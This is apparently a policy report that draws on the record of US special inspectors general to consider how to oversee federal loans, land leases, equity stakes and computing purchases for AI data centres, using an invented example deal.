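# Lessons from special inspectors general for overseeing fast-moving AI spending

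## Special inspectors general and their record in brief

In the US, an inspector general (IG) is an official who by law audits and investigates a federal body and reports to both its head and Congress. Most IGs are permanent and oversee a single agency. Special inspectors general are temporary. Congress creates each office by a separate statute, assigns it one programme or pool of money, and lets it close when the work is expected to be over. Congress has created four since 2003: for reconstruction in Iraq (SIGIR), reconstruction in Afghanistan (SIGAR), the 2008 bank rescue (SIGTARP, after the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP) and pandemic lending (SIGPR).

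All four programmes moved a lot of money quickly, much of it through contractors, banks or other outside parties. Public support for AI infrastructure has some of the same features. Government puts land, credit, capital or purchase commitments into privately run data centres, chips or the power they need ("AI infrastructure partnerships"), and a single deal can involve several agencies. The earlier offices are therefore the nearest precedent for monitoring that money, although none of them oversaw anything much like a data centre.

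### What an inspector general does

The inspector general model dates from the 1970s. In 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditors at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, Congress gave the department an inspector general by statute. The Department of Energy got one in 1977, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 more on a common pattern. The main argument for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), was that auditors who answer to a programme's manager have a conflict of interest and are badly placed to find fault with the programme.

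Under the act, an inspector general can open audits and investigations, which the agency head can block only in some cases on national security grounds. The office has direct access to the agency's records. It can also issue court-enforceable subpoenas for documents, put witnesses under oath, hire its own staff and take complaints from employees, whose identities it must protect.

An inspector general can recommend changes, such as an end to careless lending, but cannot order an agency to make them. Any pressure on the agency comes from reporting to Congress. Twice a year the inspector general sends the agency head a report, which includes a summary of earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. The deadline is seven days for "particularly serious or flagrant problems." A determined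 committee can do a lot with these reports, but Congress is not required to use them.

Reporting to both the agency and Congress is also awkward, because an inspector general needs the agency's cooperation and may then have to embarrass it in front of Congress. Inspectors general who are independent of their agencies can still be removed by the president, who dismissed 18 in early 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires.

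The work itself comes in three main forms:

- A performance audit typically examines how an agency runs an entire programme and what the programme achieves. It follows standards set by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that works for Congress, and these demand the most evidence and documentation.
- An inspection, or evaluation, usually takes a narrower subject, such as one facility or one aspect of a programme. Its standards come from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the federal offices, and they are lighter in some respects.
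- An investigation looks into suspected misconduct by a particular employee, contractor or grantee. It can lead to prosecution, to dismissal or to a ban on further government business.

The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference between audits, inspections and investigations with veterans' waiting times for medical care. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs audited waiting times at multiple facilities across a regional network, inspected access to care at one facility, and investigated employees at another who had allegedly manipulated the figures. A federal loan programme for data centres could likewise call for an audit of how the agency picks borrowers, an inspection of one site, and an investigation of a developer who may have lied on the application. An office with investigators but few auditors could easily miss a bad lending policy, even though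 it would catch the developer's lie.

### What makes the special type different

As of July 2026, the United States had 70 statutory inspectors general, all permanent. The Congressional Research Service sorts them into three types and treats special inspectors general as a fourth.

Thirty-three inspectors general are "establishment" inspectors general, who cover the Cabinet departments and larger agencies. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent. Another 30 serve "designated federal entities", mostly smaller bodies such as boards and commissions, whose heads generally appoint them. The Inspector General Act governs both groups. The remaining seven ("other permanent") work under separate statutes. Five are in legislative branch agencies, such as the Library of Congress, and two are in intelligence, one at the Central Intelligence Agency and one for the intelligence community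 as a whole.

A special inspector general has its own statute, which defines its job by money or programme instead of by agency. The practical effect is clearest in Afghanistan, where the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only what that department did, while the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) could follow reconstruction money through Defense, State, the US Agency for International Development and any other agency that spent it. No agency head had authority to cancel SIGAR's work.

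Some special inspectors general have not had authority across agencies. SIGPR, for example, sat within the Treasury and had jurisdiction only over programmes that the Treasury ran under one title of the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020. Every special inspector general's office has a separate statute and a limited life, but it has authority across agencies only if Congress writes that into the statute.

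Special inspectors general also report every quarter instead of every six months, and their reports must include a detailed statement of the obligations, spending and revenues of whatever they oversee. The shorter interval matters a good deal for a programme that commits most of its money in its first year or two. The accounting requirement may matter more, because it obliges somebody to compile complete accounts even when the records are spread across several agencies.

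A less obvious drawback of a separate statute is that later amendments to the Inspector General Act may not apply to the office it creates. The laws behind the special offices borrowed many powers and duties from that act by reference, and Congress has kept amending it. The Congressional Research Service lists several requirements for which it is unclear whether, for example, an office created in 2008 is covered by an amendment passed in 2016. One is the rule that inspectors general post their reports online within three days. The Service cites a 1938 Supreme Court decision, *Hassett v. Welch*, under which a law that borrows specific provisions from another generally adopts them as they stood at the time. The drafters of a law creating a new office would have to state whether later amendments apply.

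### The four offices

| Office | Founding law | Dates | Money overseen | Who appointed its head | Why it closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR (Iraq) | Emergency appropriations act, November 2003 | 2003 to 2013 | About $60 billion for reconstruction | Secretary of Defense, consulting the Secretary of State | Its statute tied closure to the running down of reconstruction funds |
| SIGTARP (bank rescue) | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, October 2008 | 2008 to 2024 | TARP: $700 billion authorised, later cut to $475 billion | President, with Senate consent | Congress tied its life to that of TARP |
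| SIGAR (Afghanistan) | Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2008 | 2008 to 31 January 2026 | $148.2 billion appropriated | President alone | Congress set a closing date in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 |
| SIGPR (pandemic lending) | CARES Act, section 4018, March 2020 | 2020 to 27 March 2025 | $17.5 billion in Main Street loans and $2.7 billion in direct loans | President, with Senate consent | Its five-year term ran out and Congress did not extend it |

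The inspector general of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government in Iraq, became SIGIR in 2004. The Afghanistan total comes from SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) and covers 2002 to June 2025, so it includes roughly $3.5 billion that Congress appropriated after the Taliban took over. The pandemic loan figures come from Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts* (2025).

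The money column mixes different measures. The Iraq and Afghanistan figures are appropriations, most of which the government never expected to recover. The TARP figure is a ceiling on what the Treasury could commit, largely to assets it could later sell. SIGPR's figure counts loans, and would roughly double if it counted the Treasury's original equity in the Main Street programme instead. The Treasury put in $37.5 billion and had recovered all but $3.46 billion of it by November 2024, according to SIGPR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025). Support for AI infrastructure through loans, equity stakes and purchase commitments looks more like the TARP and SIGPR rows than the other two, so a headline total for it would be at least as hard to interpret.

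The offices also divided their work differently between audits and investigations. SIGAR issued nearly 900 audits, inspections and other reports, with nearly 1,500 recommendations, and its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions. SIGTARP was mostly a law enforcement body, at least in its later years. The Treasury Department's budget page, *Special Inspector General for TARP*, shows $13.7 million of a planned $16 million going to investigations in fiscal year 2022, and three audit products completed that year. SIGTARP's last *Letter from the Special Inspector General* reports that prosecutors had charged 476 defendants after the office's investigations, and that 328 were sent to prison, including 75 bankers.

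SIGPR was small, with 21 employees in its last months and about $62 million in funding over its whole life. Its case counts say little about the loans that it existed to oversee. All four cases that SIGPR highlighted in its last quarterly report concerned fraud against other programmes, such as payroll loans for small businesses and unemployment benefits. An agreement with the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a committee of inspectors general, allowed its agents to take on pandemic fraud outside their own remit. This was probably a sensible use of experienced agents. But anyone comparing the offices by convictions should know that the number need not track the programme in the office's title. (The offices also published totals of money saved or recovered, which raise harder questions, and the section on measuring results takes those up.)

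SIGTARP's term suited long-lived deals better than SIGPR's did. Congress aligned SIGTARP's term with the life of TARP, so the office shrank as the programme did: the Treasury Department planned for 12 full-time staff in its final year, down from 43 two years before. SIGPR had a fixed end date and closed in March 2025, but the Main Street loans came due between July 2025 and January 2026, with 70 per cent of the principal payable at the end. A former official told Government Executive that SIGPR had about 40 open cases when it closed; the office referred some to other agencies, mostly the Justice Department, and closed others. SIGPR had asked for five more years. An agency's request to extend its own life deserves some scepticism, but SIGPR's term was clearly mismatched to the loans. Loans or leases for data centres could run well beyond five years, and a fixed term copied from the CARES Act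 would repeat the problem.

### Where things stand in 2026

The Congressional Research Service found no special inspector general operating when it updated its survey on 11 August 2026. Searches found no special inspector general created or proposed for AI, and none of any kind created or proposed since then.

Special inspectors general still have support in Congress, though. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2026 to create a Special Inspector General for Program Fraud. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bill to Create New Watchdog for Fraud Following Minnesota Revelations*, the new office would audit and investigate federally funded child assistance programmes and report to Congress quarterly. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action under *Special Inspector General for Program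 Fraud Act* (2026).

Other recent efforts have focused on permanent or existing bodies. Representative Pete Sessions proposed a permanent inspector general for fraud, accountability and recovery in the Treasury (Nextgov, *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog*, 2026). In June, the House passed an anti-fraud overhaul over the objections of many Democrats who feared more political influence on inspectors general (Newhouse, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*, 2026). For the war with Iran, the government relied on an existing law under which one standing inspector general leads the joint work of the Defense, State and USAID offices. The Pentagon's inspector general took that role on 12 May (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon inspector general leading comprehensive government-wide oversight of Iran war*, 2026).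 Recent practice does not obviously favour creating a new special office over these alternatives.

Anyone designing a watchdog for AI infrastructure partnerships has eight jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Trace the money. Support may take the form of a cheap lease, a loan guarantee, an equity stake or a promise to buy computing power, and some of it never appears as spending. The next section follows it through one invented data centre deal, the example campus, whose numbers later sections reuse.
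2. Choose the body. The candidates include a special inspector general, a standing one with more staff, and a committee on the model of PRAC.
3. Write its jurisdiction, meaning the money, programmes and parties that the law lets it examine.
4. Protect it from removal, from loss of funding and from quieter kinds of control.
5. Secure its access to records, including those of private partners who may regard their contracts and costs as trade secrets.
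6. Arrange for it to review deals before and while the money moves, when the terms can still change.
7. Get its findings acted on, given that it can only recommend.
8. Decide how to measure whether the office is worth its cost, preferably before it has totals of its own to defend.

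## Tracing the public money in AI infrastructure

US public support for AI infrastructure includes leases of federal land, loans and guarantees, equity stakes, shared supercomputers, purchases of computing, and tax relief. Some forms require spending, some put public money at risk, and some only give up income the government could have had. Official announcements also tend to combine public money with much larger sums from other sources, so the first step in tracing the public money is to separate the two.

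Much of the construction has not happened yet. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review of the White House's July 2025 AI plan, lists chosen sites, funding offers and permitting decisions as of 27 August 2026, but no completed data centres. The loans are further along than the leases, and several of the largest loans have closed.

### Land

The largest project on Energy Department land is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. According to a March fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026), the department is leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a Japanese-owned developer. The planned campus would have 10 gigawatts of data centres, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined the venture in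 August and is to be the tenant.

Most of the money announced for Portsmouth is not federal. Japanese funding of $33.3 billion is to pay for gas-fired power plants. This money comes under a trade and investment agreement between the two governments, so it is not strictly private either. SB Energy has promised to cover $4.2 billion of new transmission lines. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia has put $1.5 billion into SB Energy and agreed to a guarantee for the data centre. The federal contribution is the land. SB Energy has also promised to pay for faster cleanup of the site, but that bill would presumably return to the department if the company stopped paying.

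The fact sheet does not give the rent, which is the first number an auditor would want. The campus combines the federal site with nearby private land, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), so a review of the lease alone would cover only part of it.

Other Energy Department sites are at earlier stages. In July the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of generation, but NNSA (2026) stresses that the selection is not a final lease award. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* invites proposals for long-term leases "solely funded by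 the applicants."

In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop data centres on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne to do the same on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The developers would pay to build, run and eventually dismantle the centres, and would give the Army computing in return for the land. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), citing the Financial Times, puts each developer's investment at about $2 billion. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that in November the Army offered land at nine more bases on 25-year leases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. The Army will reject any proposal for a data centre without a power plant.

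The Army presents the first two projects as adding nothing to taxpayers' costs. They add no cash costs, but the Army is in effect spending the land's rental value. If a site would rent for $10 million a year on the open market and the Army receives computing worth $6 million a year, the public loses $4 million a year, and that loss would not appear in any appropriation.

### Loans and guarantees

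The Energy Department's loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, has authority to lend more than $250 billion, according to the department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). Its main deals linked to data centre demand are for power plants and transmission lines, not the data centres themselves.

| Borrower or project | Amount | Status | What it finances |
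|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power (Southern Company) | $26.5 billion | Closed February 2026 | More than 16 gigawatts of new or upgraded generation |
| Nuclear supply chain | $17.5 billion | Conditional, June 2026 | Parts with long lead times for 10 large reactors |
| Texas grid | $3.26 billion | Final, July 2026 | Roughly 100 transmission projects |
| NextEra, Duane Arnold plant, Iowa | Up to $1.9 billion | Closed September 2026 | Restart of a 615-megawatt reactor |
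| Holtec, Palisades plant, Michigan | Up to $1.52 billion | Existing loan | Restart of an 800-megawatt reactor |
| Constellation, Crane plant, Pennsylvania | $1 billion | Closed November 2025 | Restart of an 835-megawatt reactor |

How much of this counts as support for AI is a matter of judgement, and official labels are unreliable. The Department of Energy's announcement of the NextEra loan, *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026), describes power for homes and the regional grid and never mentions Google. Yet the plant will sell most of its power to Google, according to *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (Stan, 2026). *US loans $1.9B to restart shuttered Iowa nuclear plant* (Betz, 2026) also links the loan to the company's AI data centres.

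The Department of Energy itself links the Southern Company loans to data centres by listing them, along with the Palisades and Crane restarts, on its page *Powering America's AI Future*. For the other two deals, the link to data centre demand comes from press coverage. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) makes it for the nuclear supply chain deal, and Patteson's *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (2026) makes it for the Texas deal.

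The loans in the table total about $51.7 billion. Counting only those for plants that have agreed to sell power to a particular AI company would give only a few billion. Neither total is wrong, but anyone quoting one should say which loans it includes.

The most the public can lose on a loan is the unpaid balance, minus whatever the government recovers from the borrower or the collateral. This can be far less than the announced amount. A regulated utility with millions of customers is a fairly safe borrower, so the $26.5 billion loan package may well carry less risk per dollar than the loans for reactor restarts. Duane Arnold still needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the commission refused, the department would depend on NextEra or the collateral to recover any money the company had already drawn.

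### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion. By late July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The gain of about $33 billion appears in no budget document. Federal budget rules treat share purchases as spending and provide very little means of recording what the government gets back.

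The Commerce Department's stake in Intel gives it no board seat and no right to inside information, and the department has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal also removed the claw-back and profit-sharing conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant. About a third of the shares are held in escrow until Intel meets milestones under a Pentagon chip programme. Commerce's inspector general can examine the share agreement, but would need help from the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether Intel has met the milestones.

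The Intel stake is the best documented because Intel is a listed company and has to file the agreement with securities regulators, while stakes in private companies have no such filings. The government has no consolidated list of its holdings. The fullest public list is *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. As of 30 July 2026, it listed $27.6 billion of announced investments across 37 deals: 24 at Commerce, seven at Defense, six at the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank) and two at Energy. The agency counts add up to 39, presumably because some deals involve two agencies. Many of the deals concern minerals or other industries, so the total doesn't measure support for AI.

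Fortune's summary of Roytburg's article describes the stakes as "subject to no watchdog." This is a little too strong, since each agency's inspector general can audit that agency's deals. But no inspector general has the whole portfolio as its job. (Senators have proposed reporting rules and limits for the Pentagon's stakes, according to GovExec's *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill*.)

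### Computing and tax relief

The main shared facility for researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors have supplied it with resources, and it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The public risk is smaller here than with the loans, and consists of wasted machine time or overvalued donations of computing.

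The Defense Department also buys computing outright. We found no published total for its AI computing alone, and public records would omit any classified contracts. The public can lose money on computing contracts if the department overpays or commits to capacity it turns out not to need.

Federal tax relief is even harder to attribute to AI. Data centre owners can use deductions open to any business that buys equipment, and nobody has to report how much of the lost revenue relates to AI. Local relief is easier to trace. In November 2026, Pike County officials published proposed terms for the Portsmouth campus (Pike County, 2026). Each data centre building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and in exchange SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion.

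That total assumes 17 buildings. SB Energy would owe $120 million in early payments however many it built, plus about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. If it built only ten, the total would fall to about $930 million. Whether either figure is a good bargain depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise have paid.

### Who can see it now

| Form of support | What the public can lose | Where to look | Standing inspector general |
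|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department land | Rent below market value; cleanup costs | Lease and appraisal | Energy |
| Army land | Rent, if the computing received is worth less | Lease and computing terms | Defense |
| Energy loans and guarantees | Unpaid balance, less recoveries | Loan agreement and federal credit accounts | Energy |
| Equity stakes | Purchase price; gains lost through weak terms | Share agreement; securities filings for listed companies | That of the agency holding the stake |
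| Shared supercomputers | Wasted grants and machine time | Award and usage records | National Science Foundation, and those of contributing agencies |
| Defence computing | Overpayment; unused capacity | Contracts and orders, some of them classified | Defense |
| Federal tax relief | Revenue | Treasury estimates of revenue lost | Treasury's, for tax administration |
| Local tax relief | Revenue for schools and local services | County agreement | None; state or local auditors |

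The Energy Department's inspector general has the widest view, because the department both leases land and makes loans. In its budget request in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, the inspector general's office listed the loan office and the department's expanding AI programme among the high-risk areas it wanted to oversee. It also planned a data analysis system for classified programmes, and was still working to acquire the secure facility the work requires.

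The office had little spare capacity. Its funding in the previous year had covered about 6 per cent of the department's 419 programmes and activities, or roughly 25. It asked for $90 million, up from $86 million, but for 272 staff, down from the 355 supported by the previous budget. An office asking for money has reason to stress the gaps, and 6 per cent of programmes could contain much more than 6 per cent of the dollars. Still, the request predates most of the deals described here, and a 23 per cent cut in staff would leave the office poorly placed to oversee several very large loans and leases. Searches found no later plan.

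GAO's *Federal Data Centers* (November 2026) covers a related subject, the data centres that agencies run or acquire for their own use. It assessed them against five requirements set by the White House budget office. Of the 21 agencies that reported having data centres, none had fully met all five requirements. Nine said that they monitored operations with automated tools, but their documents did not always support this. The five agencies with new data centres had each only partly met the requirement to consider energy and water use.

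The law behind the requirements expired on 1 October 2026, and GAO recommended that Congress renew or replace it. These findings do not cover private campuses such as Portsmouth, but they suggest that agencies have trouble documenting even the facilities they control. Agencies may have more trouble documenting facilities that others own.

### How this differs from the earlier programmes

The recipients are few and very large. The Energy Department reported in July 2026 that it had deployed $30 billion in loans to utilities, and one company's $26.5 billion package made up almost 90 per cent of that. The bank rescue put money into hundreds of banks. A watchdog over hundreds of recipients can compare them, search for odd patterns and learn from a sample, but a single recipient leaves nothing to compare or sample. On the other hand, a small team could read every important contract, which was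 never realistic for Iraq or Afghanistan. One badly drafted clause in those contracts could matter more than many small frauds.

Secrecy is also likely to be a bigger obstacle. Special inspectors general have dealt with classified material in Iraq and Afghanistan. An AI campus may hold military secrets as well as a developer's power prices, chip orders and customer contracts, which the company will want to keep from competitors. The Army aims in the longer term to put commercial computing and sensitive military data processing on the same sites. An auditor there could need both a security clearance and a contractual right to see the company's books.

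Computing hardware is also difficult to use as collateral. A chip has to compete with better ones within a few years, whereas a power plant can earn money for decades. The price of a used AI chip in a forced sale is quite uncertain, particularly if many owners are selling at once. Even so, in August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to finance computing as a separate asset class.

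To fill that gap, a watchdog checking a loan's collateral would need actual sale and rental prices for the same model of chip at different ages. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but that is not a measure of chip resale prices. The cost falls partly because software improves, and better software could even raise what an old chip can earn.

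Finally, much of the support, such as cheap land, forgone tax and the upside on shares, never appears as spending. SIGTARP and SIGPR followed money that had left the Treasury. Quarterly accounts like theirs could cover all such money and still omit a 25-year lease at half the market rent.

### The example campus

In this invented deal, a private company is building a $10 billion data centre on land leased from the Energy Department. The public support has four parts:

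- The land, on a long lease.
- A $4 billion loan guarantee from the Energy Department. Private lenders supply the money, and the government repays them if the company does not. The company draws $800 million at month 0 and the same amount at months 6, 12, 18 and 24.
- Warrants for 5 per cent of the operating company. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now.
- A Defense Department commitment to buy $300 million of computing a year for five years, or $1.5 billion in all.

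The remaining $6 billion of the building cost is private money, so it is not counted in the public total. The guarantee and the purchases together expose the government to $5.5 billion, before counting the land. The warrants add no exposure because the government does not have to exercise them.

A search of federal spending would find much less. Under federal budget rules, the cost of a guarantee is the government's estimate of its eventual losses, after fees and recoveries, not the amount guaranteed. We assume that the estimate here is 5 per cent, or $200 million, and that the Defense Department commits its money one year at a time.

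| Part of the deal | Public exposure | Counted as spending in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Computing purchases | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Warrants | No cash at risk; a possible gain | Nothing |
| Land | Any rent below market value | Nothing |
| Total before land | $5.5 billion | $500 million |

About 91 per cent of the exposure is missing from the first-year total. If the company pays the $200 million itself, as some Energy Department borrowers do, the federal figure drops to $300 million. A careful user of a spending database might find the guarantee's face value in a separate field, but would have to know to look. The warrants would not appear even if they became valuable. If the company's shares rose by a total of $4 billion above the warrant price, the public's 5 per cent would be worth about $200 million, ignoring dilution.

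The $5.5 billion is not a forecast of losses. If the company fails at month 20, after four draws, it will owe $3.2 billion. If selling the buildings and chips recovers 70 per cent of that, the guarantee will cost the public $960 million. At 40 per cent, it will cost $1.92 billion. The Defense Department would stop paying for computing it no longer received, so its remaining commitment would not become a cash loss, though the department might have to buy computing elsewhere at a higher price.

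The guarantee and the purchases are also connected. The company repays its guaranteed loans partly with the Defense Department's $300 million a year, so one agency's purchases could keep the loans current even if other customers stayed away. The Energy Department's inspector general, reviewing the guarantee, would see a borrower paying on time, while the Defense Department's, reviewing the contract, would see computing delivered as agreed. Both could be right and still miss that the government was helping to repay loans it had guaranteed.

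## Choosing the body that does the oversight

Somebody has to read both the Defense Department's and the Energy Department's contracts to notice that Defense's purchases help repay loans guaranteed by Energy. Congress could create a special inspector general to do this. It could also put existing inspectors general under a lead office or a committee, give them more money, rely on GAO, appoint a panel of its own, or make the companies pay private assessors.

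Governments have tried all of these types of oversight body, so there is some record of how each goes wrong. They differ mainly in who decides what to examine, whether the body can follow money across agencies, and how quickly it can start.

### Special inspectors general

A special inspector general chooses what to examine within the limits of its statute. Stuart Bowen, who ran SIGIR, made the fullest case for this kind of office. He told a Senate subcommittee that it has authority across agencies and also has no other work to distract it (Bowen 2010). A standing inspector general who suddenly has to cover a large new programme must take auditors off other work.

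SIGIR also had unusual freedom over money and hiring. Congress gave it $75 million to start, with no deadline for spending it. The office could hire faster than normal civil service rules allow, and more than a third of its staff over seven years were recent retirees, who didn't mind that the jobs were temporary. Its auditors had 24 years of experience on average. They limited each audit to a few questions and published it, on average, less than six months after announcing it.

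Bowen acknowledged that SIGIR had to write its own procedures while it was already auditing. Congress changed the law on SIGIR's jurisdiction and closing date six times in seven years, and mid-career staff often left when closure seemed near. SIGIR's annual spending peaked at $38 million in fiscal year 2009 and fell to $22 million two years later, while its staff shrank from about 140 to 74.

As a remedy, Bowen proposed a permanent special inspector general for overseas operations. A core staff of about 25, costing roughly $5 million a year, would maintain the procedures, plans and computer systems. For each new operation, the office would add a temporary team costing $8 million to $24 million a year. Bowen estimated that SIGIR and SIGAR together cost about $60 million a year and thought a single office might save $20 million of that. The Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress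 had set up to study spending in Iraq and Afghanistan, also proposed a permanent office. Bowen (2011) endorsed the idea, but Congress never created the office.

Bowen was defending the kind of office he ran, and some of his arguments, such as the need to recruit volunteers, apply only to war zones. But authority across agencies would matter just as much for data centres. So would quick hiring, because the office would need people who can price a loan guarantee or judge a power contract. The permanent core may be the most useful part of the proposal for overseeing AI spending, because infrastructure deals will probably keep arriving for years and a core office could add people for a large one instead of starting from nothing.

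Special offices have sometimes started badly or late. When Bowen spoke at a hearing about SIGAR, the office was nearly three years old, and reviewers from other inspector general offices had found serious deficiencies in its work. Its first head resigned early in 2011. SIGTARP's first head took office in December 2008, more than two months after the bank rescue became law, and by then the Treasury had put well over $100 billion into banks. SIGIR, by contrast, had auditors in Iraq within weeks of starting, probably in part because its head did not need Senate confirmation.

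### A lead inspector general

In the defence act for fiscal year 2013, Congress chose a cheaper arrangement, in which existing offices share the work under one lead and keep their own staff and powers. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning overseas contingency operations*. When an overseas military operation exceeds 60 days, the chair of CIGIE picks the lead from the inspectors general of Defense, State and USAID. The lead appoints an associate from one of the other two offices, and the three write a joint plan for what they will examine.

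The current joint plan, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *FY 2026 Comprehensive Oversight Plan*, lists 39 planned or ongoing projects. The chair of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency chose the Pentagon's inspector general to lead oversight of all three operations the plan covers.

A lead inspector general can in theory start at once because the staff already exist, but the actual start depends on when other officials act. According to DoD OIG's *Overseas Contingency Operations*, the Pentagon designated one operation on 28 March 2025, and the lead role took effect 108 days later, on 14 July. The law allows 30 days for the appointment, although that period may not have begun on the day of designation.

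The quality of the work is harder to judge. Just before the first report, due in April 2015, the government contracts lawyer Plitsch thought that the law gave quite broad authority but that its effectiveness was not yet clear. That August, a commentary in VOA's *The Afghan War and the Quarterly Report on Freedom's Sentinel* (2015) said that the military part of a lead inspector general's report "has almost no meaningful content." This is one hostile opinion about an early report and a poor basis for judging a decade of work, but an office that compiles a quarterly report from other offices' material could easily produce something thin.

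A lead inspector general can also add to overlap. In Afghanistan, both SIGAR and the Pentagon's inspector general, as lead, had to report on the US effort, and agencies had to supply information to both. GAO (2017) recommended that the two offices agree in writing on who would report on what. The inspectors general accepted the recommendation but complained that the report's title and summary lacked balance. The recommendation suggests that GAO found the duplication manageable.

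The existing law applies only to military operations abroad and names only three inspectors general. A version for AI infrastructure would need a new statute that names at least the inspectors general for Energy, Defense and Commerce and defines what triggers their oversight. A fixed threshold, such as any deal in which two departments together commit more than $1 billion, would be harder to avoid than a trigger that depends on an agency head's designation.

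### The argument over Ukraine aid

Congress had approved about $113 billion for Ukraine and related needs by the end of 2022. Senator Josh Hawley and others wanted a special inspector general because the sum was very large and several agencies were spending it. They cited SIGAR as the precedent.

Opponents replied that the existing offices were already doing the work. They said a new office would take months to hire people and would recruit from the same small pool of auditors with security clearances and knowledge of weapons transfers. It would also ask busy officials for records they had already given to someone else. In 2023 the Senate rejected Hawley's amendment to create such an office.

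The existing offices did coordinate, but slowly. DoD OIG published the first joint oversight plan in January 2023, 11 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The lead inspector general law did not apply until August 2023, when the Secretary of Defense designated the US operation in Europe, Operation Atlantic Resolve, as an overseas contingency operation. Congress then settled the argument by renaming the lead. According to State OIG (2025), the defence act for 2024 made the title Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve and left the three offices' responsibilities unchanged. Because there was no separate office, the Congressional Research Service presumably had no reason to count it among the special inspectors general.

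It is unclear whether a separate office would have done better. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that the department was behind on inventory checks for more than $1 billion of sensitive weapons, so the existing arrangement could produce findings that were awkward for the department. But the formal framework went unused for 18 months because one official had not made a designation.

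The opponents' point about start-up time matters less for data centres. Much of the Ukraine aid moved within two years, so losing six months mattered a lot. Loans and leases for a data centre last much longer, so an office that started six months late could still oversee them for most of their duration, though it would miss some of the early period, when the terms are easiest to change. The point about expertise probably matters more. Few auditors understand both loan guarantees and data centres, and a new office might hire them away from the Energy Department's inspector general.

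### Committees of inspectors general

Congress first tried a committee on a large scale in 2009, for the $787 billion stimulus law. The Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board, usually called the Recovery Board, had a chair and 12 inspectors general. It published what recipients reported about their spending and ran an analysis centre that searched for risky recipients. The board closed in 2015. A 2014 law had allowed the Treasury to set up a successor to the analysis centre, but the Treasury did not. GAO warned that the government was about to lose a useful tool, but Congress did not preserve it and had to pay for something similar during the pandemic.

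That successor belongs to PRAC, which Congress created within CIGIE in March 2020. PRAC covers about $5 trillion of pandemic spending. Around 20 inspectors general sit on the committee, and CIGIE's chair picks one of them to lead it. The committee sets shared priorities and can carry out its own audits and investigations, but its members still do most of the work in their own agencies. It works across agencies mainly by getting inspectors general to share what they know.

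The pooling depends on data from many programmes. PRAC's analysis centre, which opened in 2021, collects their application and payment records and gives investigators tools to search them together. The Congressional Research Service explains that a 2016 law exempted inspectors general from the restrictions ordinary agencies face when comparing their computer records about individuals.

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee took the Social Security numbers from more than 33 million applications to two relief programmes for small businesses and had the Social Security Administration compare them with its records. In January 2023 the committee reported that applicants had used about 69,000 questionable numbers to obtain $5.4 billion. Either the administration had never issued the number, or the name and date of birth did not match its records. The lending agency could not have found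 this from its own files. But the check came almost three years after the lending began, long after the money had been paid out.

Matching of this kind would find much less in AI infrastructure, where the recipients are a few large, known companies. The same tools could instead keep a single register, organized by company, of every guarantee, lease, share stake and purchase. For the example campus, that register would list the $4 billion guarantee next to the $1.5 billion of computing purchases.

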